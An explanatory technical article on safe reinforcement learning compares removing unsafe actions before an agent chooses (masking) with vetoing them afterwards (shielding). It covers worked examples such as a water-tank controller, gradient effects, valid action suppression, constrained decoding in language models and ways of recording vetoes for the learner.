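# Removing Actions from an Agent's Menu versus Vetoing Them after Choice

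## Two points at which an unsafe action can be stopped

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. The method helped to produce AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016 (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*). A Go program can lose practice games without doing any harm, but mistakes in controlling a robot or a chemical plant can injure people or damage equipment. Researchers who want to train software on such systems therefore often add a separate component that blocks dangerous actions both during and after training.

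That component can stop an unsafe action at two points. Masking removes unsafe actions from the menu before the program chooses. A veto lets the program choose freely and blocks an unsafe choice before it takes effect. Both can enforce exactly the same rule, but they give the learning program different experience and the people watching it different information.

### The vocabulary of trial-and-error learning

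Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is working on the upper floor of a house. Its control program is the *agent*, and everything the agent deals with (rooms, furniture, a staircase) is the *environment*. The *state* is the current situation, which consists of the robot's position, its remaining charge and which patches of carpet are still dirty. The agent picks an *action*, such as driving forward or turning left. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number the designer uses to measure success, perhaps one point for each patch cleaned.

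The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, such as turning left seven times in ten and going straight otherwise. *Exploration* means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know well, in case they turn out better than the ones it usually takes. This is a problem near the staircase, because an agent that learns only from reward can learn to avoid the edge only by driving over it.

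The agent tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a factor of 0.99, at which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 today if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent has a slight reason to hurry. After each step, the learner receives a *learning record* containing the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If actions can be vetoed, the action the agent chose can differ from the one the machine carried out, and someone has to decide which of them goes into the record.

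Algorithms use these records in different ways. Q-learning keeps an estimate, written Q(s,a), of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters to make actions that led to high returns more likely.

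Learning algorithms also differ, independently of the first distinction, in whether they are on-policy or off-policy. On-policy algorithms, which include most policy-gradient methods, learn from actions that their current policy chose. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can also learn from actions chosen by another source, such as an older version of the policy or a safety device that overruled the current policy.

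### What both methods need

Masking and vetoing both need a procedure that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write this *safety check* as a function φ(s,a) in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey and benchmark of methods with hard guarantees. The function equals 1 if the procedure has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The *permitted set* in state s contains every action for which φ(s,a) = 1. For a vacuum cleaner one step from the stairs, it might contain turning and reversing but not driving forward.

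A value of 0 means that an action has not been verified as safe, though it may still be harmless. The check may reject some safe actions, so the permitted set can be smaller than the set of safe actions, but it must never permit an unsafe one.

The check also has to cover more than the next step. In the scheme of Krasowski and colleagues, an action is permitted only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one permitted action. By induction, an agent that starts in a state with a permitted action and takes only permitted actions stays safe and always has another one available until the episode ends. A check that tested only whether the next state was safe would not guarantee this. It would let a car approach a cliff at full speed, because each metre of road is safe, and would intervene only when it was too late to brake.

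### Before the choice or after it

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes both positions and gives them the names the field still uses, with variations. It calls the safety component a *shield*, meaning a safety check that a computer derives from a formal rule and a model of the environment.

In preemptive shielding, the shield reads the state and gives the agent a list of safe actions before the agent chooses. The agent picks one, and the environment carries it out and returns the next state and the reward. In post-posed shielding, the agent picks from the full range of actions, and the shield checks the choice before it reaches the environment. If the action is safe, the shield passes it on; otherwise, it substitutes a safe one. The *executed action* can therefore differ from the *proposed action*, which never happens with a preemptive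 shield.

Later work also calls the preemptive arrangement pre-shielding or action masking, and the post-posed one post-shielding or safety filtering. Krasowski and colleagues also divide vetoes by how the substitute action is chosen. *Replacement* uses a safe action chosen without regard to what the agent proposed, while *projection* uses the safe action closest to the proposal. If the vacuum cleaner proposes to roll forward 50 centimetres where only 30 are safe, projection moves it 30, while replacement might make it stop.

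Both arrangements have precedents outside machine learning. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) relate shielding to supervisory control theory, a branch of engineering from the 1980s in which a high-level controller disables certain actions of a lower-level one, much as a mask does. The first components called "shields" were closer to a veto. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) note in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* that these shields overwrote the output of a running system whenever it was about to break its specification.

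### How a shield is computed

The computation starts from a safety rule and a model of the environment. The rule, such as "the water level is below 100 at every moment", is written in a formal language, and software can translate it into a small machine that tracks whether the rule still holds. The model can be crude and can leave out anything that has no bearing on safety, but it must allow for whatever the real environment might do.

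Together the two ingredients define a game in which the agent picks actions, the environment determines what happens next, and the agent wins if the rule holds forever. Treating the environment as an opponent covers the worst case without assuming that the environment is hostile.

Könighofer and colleagues describe how to solve such a game backwards. The algorithm starts with the set of states that violate the rule. It then adds every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment has some response that leads into the set. It repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the *winning region*, where the agent can always avoid a violation. The shield permits an action if every possible response keeps the agent inside that region, and bars it otherwise.

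Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre hot water tank whose inflow valve is controlled by the agent. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second in either case. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

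Suppose the agent opens the valve when the tank holds 94 litres. The valve must then stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case water enters at 2 litres a second while nobody draws any off. The level would reach 100 litres, which breaks the rule, before the agent could close the valve. Starting from 93 litres, the level would reach at most 99, which is within the limit. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve at any level above 93 litres. Similarly, closing the valve stops inflow for at least three seconds, during which up to 3 litres can drain away, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

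Whether an action is safe depends on the valve's recent history as well as the water level. At 95 litres, the shield bars opening a closed valve. But if the valve has already been open for three seconds, it may stay open for one more, because the level can then reach 97 at most and the agent can still shut off the flow. The shield has to track both, and even this small tank produces a game with 602 states.

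None of this involves the agent's task, which is to save energy. A heater keeps the water warm, and the designers do not know how its energy consumption depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn this by trying different levels. The shield restricts this exploration only as much as safety requires. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every action the shield bars, there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which the action would create a real chance of a later violation no matter what the agent did afterwards.

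The proof depends on the model being accurate. If a faulty pump delivered 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 could bring the level to 102, and the tank would overflow even though the shield worked as designed. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that a shield can keep a vehicle out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that the vision system has recognised the obstacle. Where no model exists, Waga and colleagues build an approximate one from the agent's experience during training. In their experiments this made undesired events much rarer but could not rule them out, because the agent has to encounter some dangers before the model can include them.

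### When some risk is unavoidable

Worst-case reasoning sometimes leaves the agent unable to act. A delivery drone cannot rule out that another aircraft will swerve into it, so a strict shield would never let it take off. The usual solution is to add probabilities to the model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as it can. The paper's software permits every action whose risk is at or below a threshold the user sets. If no action in a state meets the threshold, it permits only the least risky ones.

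This is practical but weakens the guarantee. The calculation assumes at every step that the agent will be careful from then on, so an agent can take a series of small risks that each pass the check but together exceed the limit.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the total probability of disaster and leave every safe policy alone. Shields for absolute rules can do both. In their counterexample, the agent lands by chance in one of two states, each of which offers one disastrous action, and the rule limits the total probability of disaster to one half. A policy that takes the disastrous action in only one of the states stays within the limit, while a policy that takes it in both exceeds it. A shield observes only the state the agent reached, so it cannot tell the two policies apart.

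### The same check in either position

These guarantees and gaps apply to both masks and vetoes. Alshiekh and colleagues construct both kinds of shield from the same rule, model, game and winning region. The shields differ only in the last step, where one outputs a set of actions and the other outputs a single action. Pranger and Könighofer likewise compute one table of risks and let the user choose where to apply it.

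Heck and colleagues show how to convert a veto into a mask and a mask into a veto. The mask built from a veto lists every action that the veto would let through unchanged. The veto built from a mask lets every listed action through and replaces any other with a safe one. Krasowski and colleagues tested masking, replacement and projection on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor, and all three kept both systems safe, as the theory predicts.

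Masking and a veto both keep the tank from overflowing, but they leave different records. When the tank is at 95 litres with the valve closed, masking gives the agent only the option of keeping it closed. The learning record then contains "closed", and nobody can tell from it whether the agent would have opened the valve. Under a veto, the agent may propose to open the valve, and the shield keeps it closed. The water behaves as it does under masking, but the operator now has a log entry showing that the agent had proposed to fill a nearly full tank. The designer also has to decide whether the learning record should contain "open" or "closed", and whether to reduce the agent's reward for the proposal. Over many thousands of training steps, those decisions can produce different policies.

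## How masking works and what it does to the learner

When masking leaves the water tank's agent only one option, a neural network controlling the valve still computes a score for both settings. The mask changes those scores before the program uses them to choose a setting, and this change also determines what the agent learns from the step.

### From scores to probabilities

A policy network reads the state and outputs one number for every action the agent has, whether or not the action makes sense at that moment. These numbers are the *scores*, or logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

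π(aᵢ|s) = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Here lᵢ is the score of action aᵢ, and the sum runs over all actions. Just before this step, the mask replaces each barred action's score with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, and leaves the permitted scores unchanged. Since e to that power is effectively zero, the softmax divides the probability among the permitted actions in their original proportions and gives the barred actions none. Krasowski and colleagues write the same operation as dividing each permitted action's original probability by the total original probability of the permitted set.

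*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that all have a score of 1. Without a mask, each has a probability of 0.25. If the rules bar the third action, masking it raises the probability of each of the other three to one third.

The masking calculation is the same whatever the reason for barring an action. Huang and Ontañón bar moves that the rules of a game make impossible. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) uses masks to build in what human experts know. Krasowski and colleagues use masks for safety.

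### The gradient of a barred action

After the agent acts, a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the scores. With a softmax, one step changes the chosen action's score by 1 minus its probability and every other action's score by minus its own probability, with each change multiplied by the return. Suppose the agent in the four-action example picks the first action and gets a return of 1.

| | Action 1 (chosen) | Action 2 | Action 3 (barred) | Action 4 |
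|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Update without mask | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability with mask | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Update with mask | +0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

Without the mask, the update lowers the third action's score even though the agent never tried it. With the mask, the update to that score is exactly zero, because the mask replaces the network's score with a constant, so small changes to the network's score don't affect any of the probabilities. A barred action's score can still drift, because the network uses the same parameters in other states, where the action may be permitted.

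Huang and Ontañón defend learning with a mask by counting the mask as part of the policy. This step is needed because the policy gradient theorem, which justifies the updates, concerns the policy that the network computes, and the mask comes from outside the network. In any given state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are differentiable in the network's parameters, as the theorem requires. The update is therefore a true policy gradient for the masked policy, but it doesn't guarantee anything about how the network would act without the mask.

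### Masking in Q-learning

Q-learning has no probabilities to renormalise. Krasowski and colleagues describe the masked version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which computes the value estimates with a neural network. When the agent explores, it picks at random from the permitted set, and when it exploits what it knows, it picks the permitted action with the highest estimate. The value towards which each update moves the estimate also changes:

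r + γ max Q(s′,a′), with the maximum taken only over actions a′ permitted in s′

Here r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. A programmer could easily leave this change out, because restricting the agent's choices is enough to keep it safe. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows what goes wrong without it.

In their example, the agent first comes to a fork. The lower path leads to a reward of 2. The upper path leads to a second fork, where one branch gives a reward of 3 but passes through an unsafe state, and the other is safe and gives 1. Ordinary Q-learning values the upper path at 3. If the safety check applies only when the agent chooses, the agent still takes the upper path for the 3, finds that branch blocked, and ends up with 1. With the restricted maximum, the upper path is valued at only 1, so the agent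 takes the lower path and gets 2.

Kalweit and colleagues then added more of these tempting unsafe branches and compared the restricted maximum with a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. With one such branch, the restricted maximum needed 25% fewer samples to find the best policy, and with ten it needed up to 90% fewer.

A similar difference appeared in a traffic simulator, where the agent had to change lanes to stay near a desired speed while obeying rules on safe gaps, keeping right and the number of lane changes. Only the agent with the restricted maximum obeyed every rule at every step, and it also drove fast. The agent whose actions the program checked only at the moment of choice never changed lanes in any training run. Penalties for breaking the comfort and keep-right rules also gave poor results. Across 50 weightings, the cars either drove fast and broke many rules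 or drove slowly and broke few.

### Continuous actions

A steering angle can take infinitely many values, so there is no list of scores to overwrite. Krasowski and colleagues instead rescale the network's output so that the full range of actions fits into the permitted range:

executed action = (a − min A) × (max P − min P) / (max A − min A) + min P

A is the full range and P is the permitted range. If a car can steer between −10 and 10 degrees but only −4 to 4 is safe at the moment, an output of 5 becomes a steering angle of 2 degrees and an output of 10 becomes 4, so every possible output produces a safe angle.

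The formula requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. If the safe angles run from −2 to 8 degrees, the largest permitted range centred on zero is −2 to 2, so the agent loses the safe angles between 2 and 8. A box also cannot represent limits that link several actions. On a drone with two rotors, the sum of the thrusts makes it climb and the difference makes it turn, so the safe thrust for one rotor depends on the thrust of the other.

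*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extends masking to other convex shapes, meaning shapes without dents or holes, in three ways. The *ray mask* moves the proposed action in a straight line toward the centre of the permitted set until it fits. The *generator mask* describes the permitted set as a sum of line segments, and the agent chooses how far to go along each one. The *distributional mask* cuts off the policy's probability distribution at the edge of the permitted set, which makes it the closest of the three to the masked softmax. On a simulated walking robot with six action dimensions, the distributional mask took about 170 times as long to compute as unmasked training, and the researchers left it out of that test.

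The ray mask makes masking harder to distinguish from altering an action after the agent has chosen it. Its mapping is one-to-one and does not depend on the network's parameters, so it drops out of the gradient. As Stolz and colleagues point out, the learner gets the same update whether the ray mask is inside the policy or in the environment. But unlike projection, which leaves safe proposals unchanged, the ray mask shrinks both safe and unsafe proposals.

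Stolz and colleagues tested these masks with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. In a simulated three-dimensional quadrotor task, where on average only a quarter of the action space was permitted, PPO learned to control the craft with any of the three masks but learned nothing useful without one.

### Masking against penalties in a strategy game

By 2020, well-known game-playing systems used masks, but their developers usually described the masking in only a few sentences. Huang and Ontañón tested how much the mask contributed in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent had a base and a worker. It earned one point each time the worker harvested a resource and another when the worker delivered it. A game lasted at most 200 steps.

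To give an order, the agent had to choose the map square of the unit to command. Usually only two squares held a unit it could command, so a random guess was right 2 times in 16 on a 4×4 map and 2 times in 576 on a 24×24 map. The mask covered only the choice of which unit to command and which to attack, so the agent could still give pointless orders, such as harvesting in the wrong direction. Other agents had no mask and received a penalty of 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 for each invalid action. All agents trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, with four runs per setting. The table gives their average return at the end of training.

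| Map | Mask | Penalty 0 | Penalty −0.01 | Penalty −0.1 | Penalty −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 30.25 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The masked agents solved the task after 9% to 18% of the training steps, depending on the map. Most of the penalised agents learned to stop commanding units that were not there, but they failed to learn to earn anything. With a penalty of 0 on the largest map, the agent picked an invalid unit about 198 times in a 200-step game.

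The agents without a mask struggled partly because they were slow to find any reward. On the 10×10 map, they first found one after 1.6% to 3.4% of training, compared with 0.05% for the masked agents. But on the 16×16 map, the agents without a mask found a first reward after about 0.4% of training and still ended with a return of 1 or less, so slow discovery cannot be the whole explanation.

Huang and Ontañón also tried a shortcut they call naive masking, which uses the mask to choose actions but computes the updates from the unmasked probabilities. It scored 40 or nearly 40 on the three larger maps and almost 60 on the smallest, where the agent learned to cross the map for extra resources. But the policy changed much more sharply from one update to the next than with the correct gradient, which uses the masked probabilities. On the largest map, the agent took 49% of training to solve the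 task, compared with 18% with the correct gradient. Masking the agent's choices thus accounts for most of the advantage over penalties, while the correct gradient makes learning steadier.

### Why learning without a mask stalls

One explanation is that penalties are an inefficient way to teach an agent which actions are permitted. Whether an action is permitted in a given state does not vary, so the agent could learn this from a single attempt. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, argue that a penalty dilutes this fixed signal by mixing it with rewards that do vary. They still see a use for learning the mask from attempts in fields such as civil engineering, where checking every possible design change in advance would take too many resources.

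Q-learning has a similar problem when the system rejects a forbidden action. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, point out that a rejection gives the learner the same feedback as a step that earned no reward and left the state unchanged. The value of the rejected action is therefore the discount factor times the value of the best action. With a factor of 0.99 and a best action worth 10, the rejected action is worth 9.9, and the learner needs a lot of data to distinguish the two values. In a maze with 15 actions, only three of which worked in any one room, ordinary deep Q-learning reached the exit 20% of the time.

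Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, identify a less obvious cause, which they call *valid action suppression*. In their example, an agent in a corridor can "descend" only at a staircase at the far end. Anywhere else the action does nothing and wastes a step, so each update in the corridor lowers the action's score. But the network uses the same parameters to score actions in the corridor and at the staircase, so the score of "descend" also falls at the staircase before the agent has ever been there. When the agent does reach the staircase, it almost never picks the action it needs.

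They prove a bound for a simplified network in which the score of action a in state s is φ(s)·wₐ. Here φ(s) is a list of features describing the state (not the safety check φ(s,a) from earlier), and wₐ is a list of weights belonging to the action. On average, an update pushes the action's score in a visited state by an amount proportional to

π(a|s) × A(s,a)

where A(s,a) is the *advantage*, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The proof needs two conditions to hold until the agent first reaches the state s* where the action is valid:

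- In every visited state, the invalid action is worse than the best valid one by some margin. Its advantage is then negative, so the updates push its score down.
- The features of s* overlap with those of the visited states, averaged according to how hard the updates push in each. Lowering the weights wₐ then lowers the action's score in s* as well.

Suppose that there are n actions, that all start out equally likely, and that the score of action a in s* has fallen by a total of K before the agent gets there. Then

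π(a|s*) ≤ e^(−K)/n

The action's term in the softmax has shrunk by a factor of e^(−K). The changes in all the scores add up to zero, so other scores must have risen, and because the exponential function is convex, the denominator cannot be smaller than it was at the start. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 0.023 and is at most 0.00016 if K reaches 5.

An entropy bonus, a common way to keep an agent exploring, rewards it for choosing more randomly. Zabounidis and colleagues show that the bonus keeps an action's probability from falling below exp(−r/(β(1−γ))), where r is the largest possible reward, β is the weight of the bonus and γ is the discount factor. In practice, this minimum can be too low to help. With the settings they used for their largest network (β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999) and a maximum reward of 1, it is e^(−500,000).

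The researchers looked for the effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. "Descend" works only on a ladder and after the player has killed eight monsters on the current floor. Without a mask, the agent's probability of choosing it in states where it was valid fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, the probability stayed between about 0.5 and 1. In a second game, where the agent had to open doors, the probability of "open door" fell from 0.09 to below 0.001.

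Invalid actions in Craftax carry no penalty, so a wasted step is enough to cause the fall. A penalty makes the advantage more negative and should speed up the fall. That would fit the μRTS results, where the largest penalty did worst on every map, although Huang and Ontañón did not measure suppression.

The theorem assumes fixed features, but real networks learn theirs during training. To check whether the second condition is realistic, Zabounidis and colleagues compared the features of states where an action was valid with those of states where it was not, and found correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. These correlations make the explanation plausible for real networks but do not extend the proof to them.

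Suppression also fades with training. After a billion training steps, the largest network scored 43.9 in Craftax without a mask and 45.6 with one. Two smaller networks showed gaps of 1.6 and 3.5 points, and in a simpler version of the game the largest network did slightly better without the mask. In these games, training without a mask mainly delayed learning. The μRTS agents trained for only half a million steps, which makes it hard to tell a long delay from failure.

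### When the barred action pays

The barred actions in μRTS and Craftax were mostly useless to the agent, whereas safety rules often have to bar useful ones, such as running a red light to save time.

Masking works the same way in such cases, because the zero gradient, the policy-gradient argument and the restricted maximum in Q-learning do not depend on what the barred action would have earned. In the example of Kalweit and colleagues, the barred path was the most rewarding. The walking robot of Stolz and colleagues had a limit on its total motor power. The agent with the ray mask stayed within the limit and scored slightly lower than an agent trained without the limit, which exceeded it in almost all its actions.

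The comparison with penalties is harder to apply to actions that earn reward. An invalid order in μRTS earned nothing, so even a small penalty made it unattractive. A penalty on a rewarding action has to outweigh the action's gain, which the designer may not know. *VAM* (2026), a study of action masking in chess, explains that under a finite penalty, a barred action still has a reward value that the learner can weigh against others. The best policy gives barred actions zero probability, as a mask does, only as the penalty grows without limit.

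The suppression result can reverse. Its first condition is that the barred action is worse than the best valid one, which fails when the reward does not reflect the harm. If the barred action earns more reward than any permitted one, its advantage is positive, and the same formula raises its score. The shared parameters then spread that increase to similar states the agent has not yet visited, so an unmasked agent could come to favour the harmful action where it has never tried it. Zabounidis and colleagues count unsafe moves such as walking into lava as invalid, but the condition still holds in that case because lava ends the game and with it the agent's rewards.

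If a penalty is large enough to outweigh the gain, the condition holds again and suppression may return. For example, a delivery robot must not cross a road in traffic but has to cross when the road is clear. If heavy penalties teach it not to cross in traffic before it has seen a clear road, it may also become very unlikely to cross when it should. A mask that bars crossing only in traffic avoids this problem.

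A mask prevents harm only if it removes the actions that lead to it. *Learning to Recharge* (2023) compared several masks for drones that had to survey an area. Without a mask, some agents avoided crashing by never taking off. When the mask blocked only invalid actions, 10% to 20% of training flights ended in a crash or another violation, and the agents never completed the task. When the mask guaranteed safety, there were no violations, and the agents learned the task early.

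Even a mask that blocks a harmful action does not teach the network to avoid it, because the network's score for that action in masked states reflects only what it learned in other states. In Craftax, the networks of masked agents gave "descend" a probability of 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was impossible, before the mask was applied to their output. An action that is harmful in some states and rewarded in others could keep a high score in the same way. Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, note that an agent trained this way still depends on an external mask after training.

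## How a veto works and what the learner is told

When a veto blocks an action, the designer has to decide what the machine does instead and what to tell the learner about it afterwards. The machine can't avoid acting, because even doing nothing is an action with consequences, as it is for a drone in the air.

### Four responses to an unsafe proposal

The simplest way to veto an action is to refuse it and ask the agent for another, as many times as necessary. This works only if the environment can pause until the agent proposes an acceptable action. An agent that always picks its highest-valued action will also repeat the same proposal forever unless the system removes refused actions from the menu.

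A *ranked list* avoids repeated exchanges between the agent and the shield. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version, the agent submits several actions in order of preference, and the shield executes the first safe one. If none is safe, the shield chooses an action itself. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the designer still has to fix the list's length in advance.

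With replacement, the system ignores the agent's preferences and substitutes a random action from the permitted set or the output of a *fail-safe controller*, such as one that brakes to a halt. Krasowski and colleagues note that the fail-safe controller is the only feasible option when there is too little time to work out the whole permitted set. Neither kind of replacement is chosen for how well it serves the task, so a robot may stay safe but never reach its goal. To address this, Jin and colleagues' program looks several steps ahead. If the agent's policy could become unsafe within that horizon, the program simulates what would happen with the shield active, updates a temporary copy of the agent's value estimates, and uses the copy to pick an action. In their grid-world tests, even a short horizon could be enough to find the best path.

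Projection keeps as much of the proposal as safety allows. It solves an optimisation problem:

minimise dist(a, â) over all actions â with φ(s,â) = 1

Here a is the proposed action, â is a candidate for execution, and φ is the safety check. One common version plans several steps ahead, looking for a sequence of actions that starts close to the proposed action and ends in a region where a backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the solver finds no such sequence at some later step, the system continues with the previous plan. Projection needs a meaningful distance between actions, which exists for steering angles but often not for a menu of separate options.

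These responses can lead to different behaviour even when they enforce the same rule. Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the check bars the first.

| | Action 1 (barred) | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own probabilities | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Masking | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Refusing and asking again | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Random replacement | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
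| Fail-safe replacement with action 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

### Why asking again matches masking for one choice

The second and third rows of the table agree for any set of probabilities. In the example, the agent draws action 2 on the first try with probability 0.3. With probability 0.5 it draws the barred action and has to try again, so it gets action 2 on the second try with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, on the third with 0.075, and so on. These add up to 0.6. In general, if Z is the total probability of the permitted actions, the agent ends up with permitted action a with probability

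π(a) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = π(a)/Z

A mask performs the same renormalisation. Removing refused actions from the menu doesn't change the result, because the probabilities of actions 2 and 3 stay in the ratio of 3 to 2 at every draw.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to save computation. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To make the model follow a format, programs usually mask the tokens that would break it. But vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, and checking every one can be slow. Refusing and redrawing gives the same probabilities and typically needs only two or three checks. When the task was to write text that matched a pattern, masking took 6.9 seconds per example and redrawing took 0.13, with about the same accuracy.

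The equivalence assumes that a refusal changes neither the state nor the agent's probabilities. An agent that reads an error message and reconsiders its plan no longer draws its next action from the same distribution.

### Why the two can differ over a sequence

Suppose an agent must write a sequence that obeys a rule. It starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Only 1% of the continuations it would write after A obey the rule, but all of those it would write after B do.

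A step-by-step mask permits both A and B, since each can still lead to a valid sequence. The agent therefore starts with A 90% of the time, and the mask then restricts it to the rare valid continuations. If the system instead lets the agent finish, discards any sequence that breaks the rule, and starts again, each attempt has a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of producing a valid sequence that starts with A, and 0.1 of producing one that starts with B. About 8% of accepted sequences (0.009/0.109) therefore start with A.

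Both methods produce only valid sequences, but they favour opposite first steps. Rejecting whole sequences preserves the agent's relative preferences among the valid ones. To get the same result one step at a time, the system would have to weight each option by its chance of working out. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) writes the correct probability of the next token v as

p(v | text so far) × h(text so far + v) / h(text so far)

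where h is the probability that the model, left to itself from that point, would finish with a valid text. In the example, h is 0.01 after A and 1 after B. A mask in effect treats h as 1 whenever it is above zero.

The difference comes from how much the system rejects at once. If the system vetoed single steps and asked again, the agent would still start with A 90% of the time, because redrawing one step is equivalent to masking actions at that step. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up language models by drafting tokens, verifying them and redrawing those that fail.

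Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, demonstrated the distortion in a real language model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B to write a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it did about 90% of the time without a mask. When they added a mask that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1, the share ending in 1 fell to 30%. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and once it had written a 0, the mask forced it to finish 00000, which it would almost never have written on its own. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates the same case for a model that assigns every string the same probability. The rule allows 17 strings, so 00000 should appear 1 time in 17, but with a mask it appears half the time.

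Rejecting whole sequences avoids this distortion but can take a long time. The example with A and B needs about nine attempts per accepted sequence, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that in general no number of attempts is guaranteed to be enough. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reduces the number of wasted attempts by recording beginnings that broke the rule, without changing the final distribution. The system must also be able to discard a sequence before it has any effect, which is possible for a draft or a plan but not for a robot that has already moved.

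As a compromise, Lipkin and colleagues' program writes several drafts in parallel and estimates Z for each one at every step. It tends to drop drafts where Z is low, meaning that the model gives little probability to anything the rule permits next, and to copy the others. Accuracy rose from 78% with step-by-step enforcement alone to 90% on a task of writing data files to a given format, and from 18% to 53% on a task of stating a planning goal in a formal language. But it did not improve on two tasks where the check allowed a beginning only if a valid ending existed. Much of the benefit may therefore come from dropping drafts that a weaker check allows even though they have no valid ending.

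If the text has a maximum length, a model can reach a dead end even with a check that a valid ending exists. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that keeps opening brackets until it runs out of room to close them. The paper's stricter mask permits a token only if a valid ending still fits. This guarantees a valid text but doesn't account for how likely each ending is, so the method combines the mask with a simpler statistical model that estimates those likelihoods.

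All of this assumes that the model's probabilities stay fixed, but training can change them. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask on during reinforcement learning and rewards complete sequences. If sequences starting with B earn more reward, this training can raise the probability of B, even though the mask treats A and B alike.

### Four ways to record a veto

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to fill in the learning record after a veto. All four record the next state that the executed action led to.

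Take the veto from the water tank, where the agent proposes to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. Suppose the reward plus the discounted value of the next state comes to 8, and the designer has set an intervention penalty of 2. A Q-learning agent would then make these updates:

| Learning record | Value of "open" moves towards | Value of "closed" moves towards |
|---|---|---|
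| Proposed action with the reward received | 8 | no update |
| Proposed action with the reward minus the penalty | 6 | no update |
| Executed action with its reward | no update | 8 |
| Both the penalised proposal and the executed action | 6 | 8 |

Recording the proposed action with the unchanged reward teaches the agent that opening the valve is as good as keeping it closed. This is accurate while the shield is in place, because the valve stays closed either way. The agent therefore has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action.

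An intervention penalty breaks the tie between proposing a barred action and proposing its substitute. Without a veto, the penalty has to outweigh whatever the barred action earns. With a veto, the barred action earns only its substitute's reward, so the agent can always do at least as well by proposing a permitted action, and it avoids the penalty. In principle, any penalty above zero therefore makes it best to propose only permitted actions. The size of the penalty still matters in practice because learners are noisy and their value estimates are imperfect.

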